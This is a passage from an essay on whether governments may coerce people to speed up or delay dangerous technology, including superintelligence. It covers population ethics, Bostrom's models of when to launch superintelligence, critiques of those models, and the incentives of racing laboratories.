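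The danger must also come mainly from having advanced technologies rather than from developing them. If progress doubles in speed, humanity spends half as long developing each technology. If the risk per year also doubles, the total risk stays the same. If it quadruples, because laboratories running several dangerous experiments at once interfere with each other, the total risk doubles. In that case, stopping completely would be safest. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that sensible safety policy makes faster progress more likely to reduce the risk from development too, but they think that in other plausible models faster progress would not reduce it.

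If dangerous technology speeds up but laws and institutions don't improve any faster, the chance of long-term survival can fall to zero. For most of their results, the economists assume that governments set safety policy well, and they accept that bad enough policy could reverse the conclusion.

In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue more cautiously that once any risky technology exists, the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may be high. This is a reason not to freeze progress everywhere. It is a much weaker reason not to freeze a single technology, and it gives little support to a compulsory programme that speeds up one technology while the rest advance at their usual pace.

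It isn't an argument against regulation either. In the 2024 version, faster growth lowers risk largely because it "hastens the day when regulation is severe", and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept safety measures that target particular dangers and barely slow progress as a whole. Targeting also matters when trying to speed up progress. Forethought points out that if advancing all progress would be harmful but advancing some parts of it would be good, then advancing only the remaining parts is probably even worse than advancing everything. In that case, a government could have good reason to pay for vaccines while banning research into deadlier viruses.

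## Is anyone wronged if future people never exist?

Suppose a ten-year delay prevents a billion happy people from being born and affects nobody else. On the total view, this is an enormous loss. But it is hard to say whom the delay wrongs, because the only people it could deprive of anything never exist. Governments usually defend coercion by pointing to people it protects, so a loss without a victim is a weaker reason for coercion than its size suggests.

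### Four verdicts on the missing billion

The main views in population ethics differ on whether the delay makes things worse at all. We can compare them by scoring each person's lifetime well-being, with zero for a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Suppose 100 billion other people have a well-being of 50 each, and each of the missing billion would have had 60.

The total view adds up everyone's well-being, so the delay loses 60 billion units. The average view ranks outcomes by average well-being, which the delay lowers from about 50.1 to 50. Critical-level views, which the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson developed, count an extra life as an improvement only to the extent that its well-being exceeds a fixed level above zero. If that level is 20, the delay loses 40 billion units. On the simplest person-affecting view, one outcome is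 worse than another only if it is worse for someone, so this delay loses nothing.

| View | What the delay loses | Main cost of the view |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 60 billion units | A huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller, flourishing one |
| Average | A tenth of a point of average well-being | Adding miserable people can improve a world that is more miserable still |
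| Critical-level | 40 billion units | Adding one person in agony can be better than adding many who are mildly happy |
| Person-affecting | Nothing | It struggles to explain what is wrong with leaving future people badly off, or with creating miserable ones |

The total view leads to a problem that the philosopher Derek Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. Ten billion people with 80 units of wellbeing each have 800 billion units in total, while a trillion people with 1 unit each have a trillion. On the total view the second world is better, although nobody in it has a life much better than nothing.

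The average view avoids this, but it implies that we could improve a world of ten extremely unhappy people by adding an eleventh who is slightly less unhappy, a case described in *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022). It also makes the value of a life depend on how well off strangers are. If the missing billion would have had 40 instead of 60, the delay would raise the average and count as an improvement, even though they would all have been happy.

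With a critical level of 20, adding the trillion lives at welfare level 1 is no longer an improvement, because each counts as a loss of 19. But adding a hundred people at 10 also counts as a loss, of 1,000 in total, while adding one person in agony at −100 counts as a loss of only 120. On this view, someone who had to add either the hundred people or the person in agony should add the person in agony.

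Person-affecting views fit a common belief about having children. Most people think a couple may choose not to have a child who would be happy, but must not conceive a child they know will have a life full of suffering. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry. It is hard to justify, because if a happy child gains nothing by being created, it is unclear why a miserable one loses something. One answer is that existence can be worse for a person than never existing but cannot be better. Caviola and colleagues cite work by the philosopher Jacob Nebel suggesting that this answer is easier to defend than it looks.

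### How neutral lives swallow losses

On a more careful version of the person-affecting idea, adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. The philosopher Kieran Setiya relies on this neutrality when he argues that small risks of extinction should not swamp our other concerns. Steele (2022) replies in *Neutrality about creating good lives* that neutrality has disturbing consequences of its own.

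Defenders of neutrality, the view that adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse, say that the original world and the enlarged one are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. They can't call the two worlds equally good because that leads to a contradiction. Suppose a third person is added to a world of two, with a well-being of either 4 or 5. If both enlarged worlds were exactly as good as the original, they would be as good as each other, but the one with 5 is better.

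The trouble is that incommensurability spreads to other comparisons. Suppose two people have 3 and 4, and we add a third at 1, which is neutral. Then we give all three 3, which is an improvement because the total rises from 8 to 9 and everyone is equally well off. The final world therefore cannot be worse than the first, even though one of the original two has lost a point and the other has gained nothing. The philosopher John Broome calls neutrality "greedy" because it can cancel out losses in this way. It can also cancel out gains. By Steele's reckoning, world peace among very happy people is probably not better than human extinction if it comes with enough extra lives.

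The same reasoning applies to the conscripted engineers. Suppose the original world has no prison terms and no extra people, and in another world a few thousand engineers go to prison and a billion more happy people exist. If we rank populations of equal size by total well-being, the world with the prisons is better than one with free engineers and a billion extra people whose lives are barely worth living. Adding those barely good lives to the original world would have been neutral, so the world with the prisons can't be worse than the original. It can't be better either, because it is worse than a world with free engineers and a billion extra people who are very happy, and adding those people would also have been neutral.

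Neutrality therefore undermines the government's claim that coercion improves the world, but it also undermines any claim that coercion makes the world worse, so the engineers' defenders would have to appeal to the engineers' rights instead. Steele thinks that some version of neutrality may be defensible, but she would rather dispute whether our ordinary choices put so many future lives at stake.

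*Puzzles for everyone*, a forum essay defending the total view, suggests that a theory should rank a utopia above both a vast world of barely good lives and a barren rock. The total view gets only the second comparison right, and neutrality gets neither right. A compromise would treat lives of middling quality as neutral and very good lives as improvements. It would give no weight to most of the trillion lives in the repugnant conclusion, but it could still count the missing billion as a serious loss.

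### What people think

Setiya also appeals to common opinion. He says many people would see a bigger gap between world peace and the death of 99% of humanity than between those deaths and extinction. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked members of the public a similar question. They ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Of the 213 who ranked them in that order in the basic version of the survey, only 50, or 23%, thought that going from 80% to 100% was worse than going from none to 80%.

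The majority's answer makes sense if one counts deaths, since in a world of eight billion people the first step kills 6.4 billion and the second kills 1.6 billion. On the total view the second step is far worse, because it also prevents all future generations from existing. But the answers changed when the researchers reminded people that humanity could recover from a partial catastrophe and go on to a long future. About half of a British sample and just under 40% of an American one then thought the second step was worse. People were also more likely to think so if extinction would prevent a utopia.

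Caviola and colleagues asked about happy and unhappy lives more directly, in nine experiments with 5,776 participants. People thought it bad to create an unhappy person but also, contrary to neutrality, good to create a happy one. The economist Dean Spears had earlier asked people about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% thought the child's future happiness and suffering were both morally relevant to the decision, and only 15% thought suffering alone was.

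It is less clear how evenly people weigh the two. The philosopher William MacAskill reports that survey participants were as positive about creating a happy person as negative about creating an unhappy one. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* objects that this is true of only one question in the survey.

In answer to other questions, people required much more happiness than unhappiness. In one experiment, 474 Americans considered one of two worlds. In the first, some of 1,000 people were as happy as if they were falling in love and the rest were as unhappy as if they were being tortured. In the second, everyone had both experiences. On average, participants said that about 75% of the people, or of each person's time, would have to be happy for the world to be worth having. Torture may be more intense than falling in love, so a second experiment, with 356 participants,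 described happiness and unhappiness on a scale from −100 to +100. People still wanted 65% of the population to be happy when the happiness and unhappiness were both mild, and 72% when both were extreme. By that standard, a settled galaxy in which 30% of people suffered extremely would not be worth having, and delaying it would lose nothing.

These judgments are hard to turn into a theory. Participants cared about both total and average well-being, and some preferred adding suffering people to a miserable world if that raised the average. They gave more weight to the total when prompted to reflect. A commenter on *The psychology of population ethics*, a forum post about the research, doubts that people can judge an extra life without thinking of its effects on parents and society. If they can't, their approval of a happy birth may partly reflect the pleasure it gives the family.

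Surveys can still show that philosophers are wrong when they claim that everyone finds their view obvious. Neutrality is less popular than many of its defenders suppose. But Caviola and colleagues asked which populations are better, and they point out that a person may think an outcome better without thinking it permissible to bring it about. In a small pilot study that they cite, the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman asked 14 people to imagine a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and other people a minute each of similarly intense pleasure. Nobody would press it to give ten others the pleasure, and all but one said that no number of others would be enough.

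### The delay changes who is born

In the case of the missing billion, everyone else lives exactly as before. A real delay would also change which people exist. Who is born depends on who meets whom and when they conceive, and a major technology affects both. If the technology arrives ten years late, hardly anyone alive a few centuries later would have existed had it arrived on time.

Suppose a woman born in 2300 has a disease that the technology would have eliminated. If the technology had arrived on time, she would never have been born, and someone healthier would probably have lived instead. As long as her life is worth living, she can't say the delay left her worse off. This is the non-identity problem, and it means that a delay may have no victims in the distant future, even if everyone living then is much less happy than the people who would have lived without the delay.

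Most people find that hard to accept, including many who don't care about creating extra happy people. Mogensen notes that they are often drawn to Parfit's principle that, of two populations of the same size, the one with higher average well-being is better, even if it consists of different people. Someone who accepts this principle has given up the simplest person-affecting view, but can agree that delay makes the future worse whenever it lowers the quality of life and still ask whether anyone is obliged to prevent it.

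### Better without being obligatory

Mogensen addresses that question with the example of Hiroko, a woman who plans to have a child. If she conceives now, an infection will cause the child to be born blind. If she waits a year, the infection will clear and she will have a different child, who can see. Mogensen assumes that blindness lowers a person's welfare, and invites readers who disagree to substitute another condition. He accepts that waiting would be better, but argues that Hiroko may not be obliged to wait.

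Mogensen shows why by changing Hiroko's options. If she could have only the blind child or no child, she could permissibly have the blind child. If she could have only a sighted child or no child, she could permissibly have none. Anyone who says she must choose the sighted child over the blind one therefore has to explain what creates that duty. Mogensen does not claim that this proves she may choose the blind child over the sighted one, because permissions in two choices don't always carry over to a third.

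One explanation is that Hiroko loses little by waiting because she can become a mother either way, whereas forbidding her to have the blind child in the first variation would leave her childless. Mogensen replies by supposing that she would be just as happy without children. It would still be permissible for her to have the blind child, so her own loss can't be what matters.

The fact that waiting would lead to a better outcome doesn't seem enough to explain why she must wait. Having a sighted child is arguably also better than having none, but few people think she must have one.

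The philosopher Elizabeth Harman offers a third explanation. She argues that creating a blind child harms it, and that this is wrong if Hiroko could give another child the same benefits without the harm. Mogensen compares Hiroko to a doctor who can save only one of two patients. The doctor isn't obliged to choose the one who would recover painlessly over the one who would recover painfully.

Many readers will still feel that Hiroko ought to wait. Mogensen suspects that this feeling depends on our idea of a normal life. If waiting would instead give her a child with superhuman senses, few people would think she had a duty to wait. Most improvements to the distant future would likewise replace people who are already well off with others who are even better off.

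The missing billion is an even easier case for Mogensen than the blind child. It resembles the choice between a happy child and no child, where almost everyone agrees that Hiroko may remain childless. Defenders of the total view will answer that a billion lives matter more than one. Mogensen replies that if Hiroko may conceive without delay once, she may do so every time she faces the same choice, and the total loss can then grow without limit. This step is open to doubt, because someone may be free to refuse any single request for charity but not every request she ever receives.

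To explain how so much value could fail to create a duty, Mogensen distinguishes two kinds of strength a reason can have. Its requiring strength is its power to make other options wrong, and its justifying strength is its power to make an otherwise wrong act permissible. For example, someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch is obliged to go rather than spend the afternoon playing video games. A chance to save a life at great personal risk would justify breaking that promise, but it wouldn't oblige her to take the risk, even if she would otherwise spend the afternoon playing video games.

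On what Mogensen calls the Non-Requiring View, the happiness of a possible child has justifying strength but no requiring strength. A couple may have the child despite the burden on themselves, their other children or the environment, but they may also decline. To preserve the procreation asymmetry, he adds that we have a reason with requiring strength not to create a life of suffering. Happy lives can still justify creating the unhappy ones that come with them, so the view permits humanity to continue even though some future people will have terrible lives.

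This does not settle whether a government may use coercion. Mogensen's view implies that no government has to conscript engineers for the sake of the missing billion. But if happy lives have justifying strength, they might still make conscription permissible, and the argument for coercion requires only that. Whether they do depends on how this strength compares with the engineers' rights. A couple who accept a heavier workload to have a child mostly burden themselves and their family, and it doesn't follow that they may force their neighbours to raise the child.

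### Claims on behalf of people not yet born

Other philosophers think that future people can have claims on us despite the non-identity problem. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran grants this for the sake of argument and tries to show that the claims would be very weak. She uses contractualism, the theory that an act is right if it is allowed by principles nobody could reasonably reject. In the version she discusses, people may object to a principle only because of how it affects them. This version also compares complaints one by one instead of adding them up, so a hundred headaches never outweigh a death.

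In her main example, 100 million people each have a 0.005% risk of developing a fatal disease, and Arthur already has it. We can either remove everybody else's risk or almost certainly cure Arthur. Treating the group would save 5,000 lives on average. But if we look at each person's prospects, Arthur's complaint against near-certain death easily outweighs any other individual's complaint about a 0.005% risk.

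One might reply that 5,000 people really will die, whoever they turn out to be, and that their complaints are as strong as Arthur's. Curran answers that this is true only if the risks are independent, whereas catastrophes usually kill everyone or no one. If the disease were like that, the treatment would remove a 0.005% chance that all 100 million die. We couldn't expect it to save anybody, and each person could still complain only about a tiny chance of death.

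Speeding up progress might help future people more reliably, but Curran thinks a five-year speedup would improve each person's life only slightly. An engineer facing prison would have a much stronger complaint than any of those future people.

Curran's argument has an uncomfortable implication for people alive now. If a volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing a city of ten million people, her argument seems to imply that the government should cure one dying patient instead of protecting the city. Curran replies that a government can justify a whole programme of disaster protection, because some of the disasters will almost certainly happen and the programme will then save lives. She admits that this reply does not obviously justify a programme with only a 70% chance of saving anyone. Contractualists could justify such a programme by adding together complaints of similar strength, but this would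 weaken their rule against adding complaints.

Curran keeps the size of the future population fixed, so she does not consider whether people could complain about never existing. Such a complaint would be serious, since it would concern the loss of an entire life, but nobody would exist to make it.

Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational Moral Inequality and the Long-Term Future*, comes closest to identifying someone who is wronged. He argues that people in the distant future already have rights against us as "expected persons", meaning people who are sufficiently likely to exist. Suppose we spend money on trivial benefits for ourselves when it could have protected people two thousand years from now from severe climate change. Floris thinks we wrong them now, even if some generation in between solves the problem. He compares them to the dead, whose wishes can bind us although they no longer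 exist.

He answers the non-identity problem by arguing that we can owe something to whoever will exist without knowing or determining who they will be. If we ignore the interests of expected persons, we fail to respect them, even if a different policy would have produced different individuals. The woman born in 2300 could therefore complain about our conduct without claiming that it made her worse off.

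Floris gives expected persons a lower moral status than the living, because he thinks being expected matters only for the sake of actually being a person. When their interests are equally weighty, the living come first. If money for climate protection could instead relieve long-term hunger today, and the two mattered equally, we should spend it on the hungry. But a serious interest of future people can override a minor interest of ours.

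These rights protect people who will probably exist, and it is doubtful that they include a right to be created. Floris distinguishes expected persons from "merely possible persons", who could have existed but never do, and the missing billion seem to belong in the second group. Having been expected until the government decided on the delay does not seem to change this. If it did, a couple who firmly planned a child and then changed their minds would wrong the child they never had, which is very hard to believe. It is more natural to read the rights as conditional, meaning that if people are going to live, we owe them tolerable conditions. Floris's examples include a sustainable environment and sufficient material resources.

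The requirement that expected persons be sufficiently likely to exist also excludes many of the people included in expected-value estimates. Most of the 100 trillion future people in the estimate by Greaves and colleagues come from a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years. Floris doesn't say how likely a person's existence must be, but 0.1% seems a low threshold for having rights. He leaves open whether a person's status might instead rise with her probability of existing, which would give those people only very weak claims.

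### Enforcement without a claimant

When the police stop an assault, they protect a victim, and when a court makes a debtor pay, it enforces the creditor's claim. In both cases the person coerced has no right to do what the state prevents, and officials can tell him who would suffer if he did it. A government that conscripts engineers so that a billion more people will exist can't name anyone the engineers would wrong by staying at home.

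Even if nobody is wronged when future people never exist, that does not mean that all coercion for the sake of future lives is illegitimate. States tax people to pay for museums and astronomy, although nobody has a personal claim to a new telescope. Defenders of the total view can add that an impersonal loss is still a loss, and ask why a billion good lives should count for less than a museum. This is a fair question for anyone who accepts taxes for research. But ordinary defences of imprisonment depend far more on what the prisoner has done, or would do, to somebody.

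Floris's account does allow the state to act on behalf of future people when they will exist and be harmed. If a company leaves waste that will poison whoever lives nearby in a thousand years, officials can fine it on behalf of those people. They could defend some restrictions on dangerous technology in the same way, when it threatens to leave future people in terrible conditions. If the technology threatens extinction instead, there may be no future people to have such a claim, and the clearest victims are the people it would kill. Officials defending a compulsory programme to speed up a technology would likewise have to appeal to the claims of people already alive, such as patients who will die if a cure comes too late.

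## What does delay cost people who are already alive?

About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a future technology might cure. Someone who gives no weight to creating extra happy people can still count those deaths against delay, and may want the technology even sooner than a defender of the total view does.

The total view justifies a much longer delay to reduce existential risk than a view that counts only people now alive. On the total view, removing one percentage point of existential risk is worth Bostrom's 10 million years of delay. For the roughly eight billion people now alive, a percentage point of extinction risk means 80 million expected deaths, and ordinary causes kill that many people in less than sixteen months. If a technology would end ordinary deaths, delaying it longer than that to remove one percentage point of risk would lose more of their lives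 than it saves.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom examines this trade-off for superintelligence in his 2026 paper. Some critics compare developing it to playing Russian roulette, which a person can safely decline to do. Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky heart surgery, because a patient who declines the operation eventually dies of the disease.

His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence today with never launching one. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If the launch goes well, he assumes that medicine will keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of disaster, launching raises life expectancy as long as

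(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

This tolerance for risk comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the ceiling on risk would fall to 33%. Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But a gamble can raise life expectancy without being worth taking. Bostrom observes that few people would toss a coin to double their remaining years or die immediately.

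### Waiting while people die

In the next model, people can postpone the launch while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the rate at which the risk of disaster falls. By Bostrom's formulas, life expectancy is highest if people wait until that risk has fallen to

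p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

and launch at once if it is already lower.

Each extra year of waiting makes the launch safer, but 2.5% of the people waiting die each year. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. By then, the risk is about 19% and a fifth of the people alive at the start have died, but waiting still raises the average person's chance of living through a successful launch from 50% to 64%.

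Slow safety research can be a reason to launch sooner. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, it is best to launch at once whenever the risk is below 69%, because most people would die before the research made much difference. If the risk halves every year, it is worth waiting until it falls to about 3%, which takes 3.9 years if it starts at 50%.

But a constant death rate of 2.5% a year overstates the deaths from a short delay. At that rate, 200 million of today's eight billion people would die in the first year. Actual deaths are 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year (0.8%), because most people now alive are decades away from the ages at which they are likely to die. With a rate of 0.8%, the same formula gives a wait of about twenty years instead of 9.4. The right figure is probably somewhere in between, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

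Bostrom then adds further assumptions one at a time. The waits below come from his tables, and the risk ceilings follow from his formulas.

| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk if safety never improves | Best wait if a 50% risk falls 10% a year | Best wait if a 20% risk falls 10% a year | Best wait if a 50% risk falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 97% | 9.4 years | 8 months | None |
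| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 44% | 11.3 years | 2.6 years | 29.1 years |
| Discounting, and life after the launch is twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years | None | None |
| Both of these, plus aversion to risk | 61% | 8.4 years | 1.1 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting matters so much because it reduces the value of a longer life. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years, while one of 40 years is worth about 18. A successful launch then offers people less than twice what they already have, instead of 35 times as much. Someone who cares less about the distant future should therefore be more reluctant to risk her present life for it. If life after the launch would be far better as well as longer, discounting can have the opposite effect, because an impatient person wants the improvement soon.

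The last row assumes a mild aversion to risk, which Bostrom takes from studies of how people value longer lives. By itself, this aversion makes 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40 years. Even in this more cautious version, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the launch happens when it still has a 20.6% chance of killing everyone.

Safety research may also speed up once the system exists, because researchers can test it directly. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, superintelligence is ten years away, the risk falls by 5% a year until then, and the first 1.3 years of testing cut it almost in half. If the risk starts at 50%, the best plan is to skip the ten-year wait if possible, test for 1.3 years, and launch at a risk of about 26%. Waiting the ten years before testing would lower the risk to about 16%, but on his assumptions the extra safety isn't worth a decade of deaths.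 Cases like this one give the best support to a government that wants to speed up development for the sake of people now alive, but even here it would have to allow a pause for testing before launch.

If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, it is better to let the results determine the length of that pause than to fix it in advance. Bostrom compares a fixed pause with a policy of launching after good results and waiting after bad ones. Testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 in one scenario and lengthens it from 3.9 to about 5 in another, and people are better off with testing in both. A permit that depended on test results could keep this benefit, unlike a law that banned deployment for a set number of years, but Bostrom doubts that officials could specify the right criteria precisely enough.

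### Whose forty years?

Remaining life expectancy varies widely around the 40-year average, so any single launch date will be too late for some people and too early for others. When a 50% risk falls by 10% a year, the formula gives a best wait of about four months for someone who can expect to live ten more years, and almost thirteen years for someone who can expect sixty.

Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch. People who are old, sick or poor tend to have less to lose from a failed launch, and many won't live long enough to see a safer one. He thinks people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger. He gives no figures for how much earlier the launch should be.

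Bostrom questions whether having already had a long life weakens an old person's claim to more. He asks us to imagine a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they receive a therapy that would let them live to 50, when there is only one dose. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to it merely because he has lived for fewer years. Bostrom also rejects the idea that a life is complete at about seventy. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their remaining time, but not of what risks they would impose on their grandchildren to get more of it.

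Old people may nevertheless have a large say in the decision. *Nick Bostrom Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a forum commentary on Bostrom's paper, points out that they dominate Western politics and so have an extra incentive to rush.

Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he does not conclude that governments should speed up AI. One reason he gives is that nobody fully controls the timing of AI development, and attempts to change it can backfire.

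### Would the patient agree?

The disclaimer does not satisfy the mathematician Haggstrom. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls the restriction to people now alive "a kind of deniability clause" and says it lets Bostrom argue for haste without taking responsibility. Bostrom has told other critics that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth knowing. This is a fair defence of the research, but it also means that nobody should treat 9.4 years as his advice.

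Doubts that superintelligence would cure ageing, or that the cure would reach anyone but the rich, make little difference to the simplest model unless they are very strong. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that a successful launch leads to 1,400-year lives, and that otherwise people get their usual 40. Life expectancy after a successful launch is then 176 years, and the risk ceiling is still 77%.

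A better objection is that medicine might overcome ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this could justify a much longer delay. He says that if it became clear that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, waiting fifty years would carry no more risk of death than waiting less than ten years does now. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although its likelihood could change the best launch date by decades. The possibility gives a government that wants to save today's patients a reason to try taxing people to fund research on ageing before it considers conscripting anyone to build a superintelligence.

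The models also assume that nothing worse than death can happen, which *Nick Bostrom Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts among the paper's main weaknesses. If a failed launch led to 1,400 years of misery, as bad as the years after a successful launch would be good, the 97% ceiling would fall to 49%.

Haggstrom's main complaint is that people want more than long and pleasant lives. He suspects the average person would think it crazy to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom does consider people's love for their families, but he thinks its effects roughly cancel out, because a grandmother might prefer to wait for her grandchildren's sake while they might prefer to hurry for hers.

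This reply works for relatives who are already alive, but it leaves out the wish that humanity continue, which extinction would frustrate and ordinary deaths do not. The people who have this wish are alive now, so a person-affecting view can count it. If they cared about humanity's survival as much as about their own 1,400 years, and only the launch threatened it, the best wait for a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year would be about 17 years instead of 9.4. Bostrom has answered that voters and governments place little weight on people who might live thousands of years from now. He is probably right, but someone can be horrified at the thought of belonging to the last generation without caring much about people in the year 5000.

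In Bostrom's calculation, a 20% chance that everyone dies is also no worse than the certain death of one person in five, though these are very different disasters. He notes that the probability of disaster can stand for the share of the population that we expect to die. Almost nobody would let a government kill 1.6 billion people so that the rest could live longer. Bostrom has replied to a similar example that killing people may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the expected results are the same. But a government that forces engineers to build the technology does more than allow progress to continue, so it can't rely on this distinction.

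A heart patient decides for herself whether to have the operation, whereas a launch would expose everyone to the risk, including people who had refused. Haggstrom wants the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and criticizes Bostrom's paper for not mentioning consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban.

People can withhold consent to a delay as well as to a launch. A dying woman might gladly accept a 20% risk of being killed by a failed launch, though she would never accept it if she were healthy, and a majority that votes to wait overrules her. The usual distinction between doing and allowing harm suggests that launching needs more consent than waiting, because a failed launch would kill healthy people, while a delay would leave her with a disease she already has. This is less clear if the state enforces the delay with a ban, since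 it would then be stopping people who were trying to help her.

### Riches and extra years

Economists have studied a similar risk in which the main benefit is wealth. As Bostrom describes it, the economist Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), imagines a utilitarian planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The planner's choice depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

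A simplified example shows why. Suppose a year of life at today's standard of living is worth 6 units, and people must decide whether to risk immediate death for a chance to be richer for the rest of their normal lifespans. For one group, every doubling of consumption adds about 0.7 units a year, however rich they already are. For a more risk-averse group, the first doubling adds 0.5 units a year and each later doubling adds half as much as the one before, so no amount of wealth can add more than 1 unit a year. The table gives the highest risk of death that each group should accept.

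| Increase in consumption | Every doubling adds 0.7 units | Each doubling adds half as much as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 28% | 13% |
| 1,000 times | 54% | 14% |
| 1 billion times | 78% | 14% |

For the second group, becoming a billion times richer is hardly better than becoming ten times richer, and neither is worth much risk to a life that is already good.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a cautious conclusion for this sort of reason. They compare futures ranging from extreme abundance to human extinction, and ask how much risk a benevolent planner should tolerate for faster growth. With what they consider realistic risk aversion, the planner would give up a great deal to prevent extinction, and may even prefer to do without the technology if the risk can't be reduced to zero. This result can change only if the benefit people get from consumption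 can grow without limit, as in Jones's model, and even then the planner would give up a lot for safety.

Longer lives are a much stronger reason to gamble than wealth is. If success also doubled the life expectancy of the second group, the highest acceptable risk would rise from 14% to 57%, because each additional year is worth about as much as the last. Bostrom likewise reports that Jones's planner tolerates far more risk when AI also reduces mortality. Jones and most of the other economists Bostrom discusses take an impersonal perspective, but the same reasoning applies to people now alive, for whom the case for haste depends much more on curing ageing than on making everyone rich.

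### Victims on both sides

A government that conscripts engineers to hasten a cure for ageing can at least say whom it is trying to save. If the cure ended ordinary deaths, having it ten years earlier would save about 620 million people at today's death rate, some of whom are already ill. A few thousand prison terms still look like a small harm by comparison.

The loss to people already alive has an upper limit, unlike the loss in the supercluster. If all eight billion people lived for 1,400 years, they would have about 11 trillion years of life in total. By Bostrom's 2003 estimate for biological humans, a delay of about a hundredth of a second loses that much life in the supercluster. So someone who holds a person-affecting view can't outweigh every objection to coercion just by positing an ever larger loss.

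The government's rush to develop the technology endangers the same people it is meant to save. If the rush adds more than about eight percentage points to the risk that the technology kills everyone, the programme kills more of them, on average, than it saves. The conscripted engineers face that risk too, and they also lose their freedom. Unless an enforced ten-year ban removes at least eight percentage points of risk, it leads to more deaths among people alive today than it prevents, and the families of patients who die in the meantime will know that the ban delayed the cure.

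## What is the case for using coercion?

A government that wants to speed up or delay a technology can try persuasion or payment before it threatens anyone. Defenders of coercion therefore have to explain why these milder methods would fail, as well as why the goal is worth pursuing. One common explanation is that people who all want the same result may still not get it if each acts alone.

### When everyone would rather go slower

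Suppose two rival laboratories, A and B, are developing a dangerous technology, and both would like a slow pace that leaves time for testing. Each can keep to that pace or race ahead. We can score each outcome by how much each laboratory likes it. If both keep to the slow pace, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it captures the market and gets 4, while the other gets 0. In each pair of numbers below, A's score comes first.

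| What the laboratories do | No penalty | Penalty of 2 for racing |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the pace | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A keeps to it, B races | 0, 4 | 0, 2 |
| A races, B keeps to it | 4, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

Without a penalty, each laboratory does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing earns it 4 points instead of 3 if its rival is cautious, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. So both race and get 1 point each, although they would get 3 each if both were cautious. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A 2-point penalty for racing makes caution the better choice in both cases. Both laboratories are then cautious and get 3 points each, and neither incurs the penalty.

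For the threat to be credible, the expected penalty must be greater than the 1 point a laboratory gains by racing. If inspectors catch only a third of offenders, the penalty must be more than 3 points.

Before the first nuclear test, American scientists calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it would not. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that they had instead found a 1% chance of destroying all life, and that settling the matter would have taken ten more years. They would presumably have wanted humanity to wait, but they might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that Hitler might not wait.

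Bostrom (2002) points out in *Existential Risks* that strategic bargaining can make it impossible to bribe every reluctant country into a treaty, even if all of them would gain from it. A country that knows its signature is required can keep demanding more.

This is the least objectionable reason for coercion, because the laboratories could reasonably ask for the penalty themselves. But it doesn't apply to a laboratory with different preferences. If B thinks the technology is safe, it may prefer racing over having everyone go slowly. The penalty then overrules B, and defenders of the penalty need another reason for it. Disputes about dangerous technology are often partly of this kind, because people disagree about the danger.

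If the laboratories agree that the danger is grave, they may not need a penalty. Suppose each believes that racing could kill its own staff along with everyone else, so that racing alone is worth only 2 points. Each then prefers to keep to the pace as long as the other does. They need to check on each other, which they could do by inviting inspectors.

The scores also leave out everyone except the laboratories. Two firms that agree to keep prices high are in the same position, since both gain from the agreement and each could gain more by secretly breaking it. Most governments forbid such agreements because they make customers pay more. Patients waiting for a cure might likewise object to laboratories agreeing to go slowly.

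Collective action problems can also justify compulsory funding for research. If everyone would benefit from a cure but each person would rather let others pay for it, a tax can make all of them better off. People in the distant future can't take part in this bargain, so the value of their lives counts in it only if people today care about them. If a million taxpayers would each give £10 to speed up space settlement if the others did too, a tax would give them what they want, but it would not benefit a taxpayer who doesn't care about space settlement.

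### Taxes, juries and blood samples

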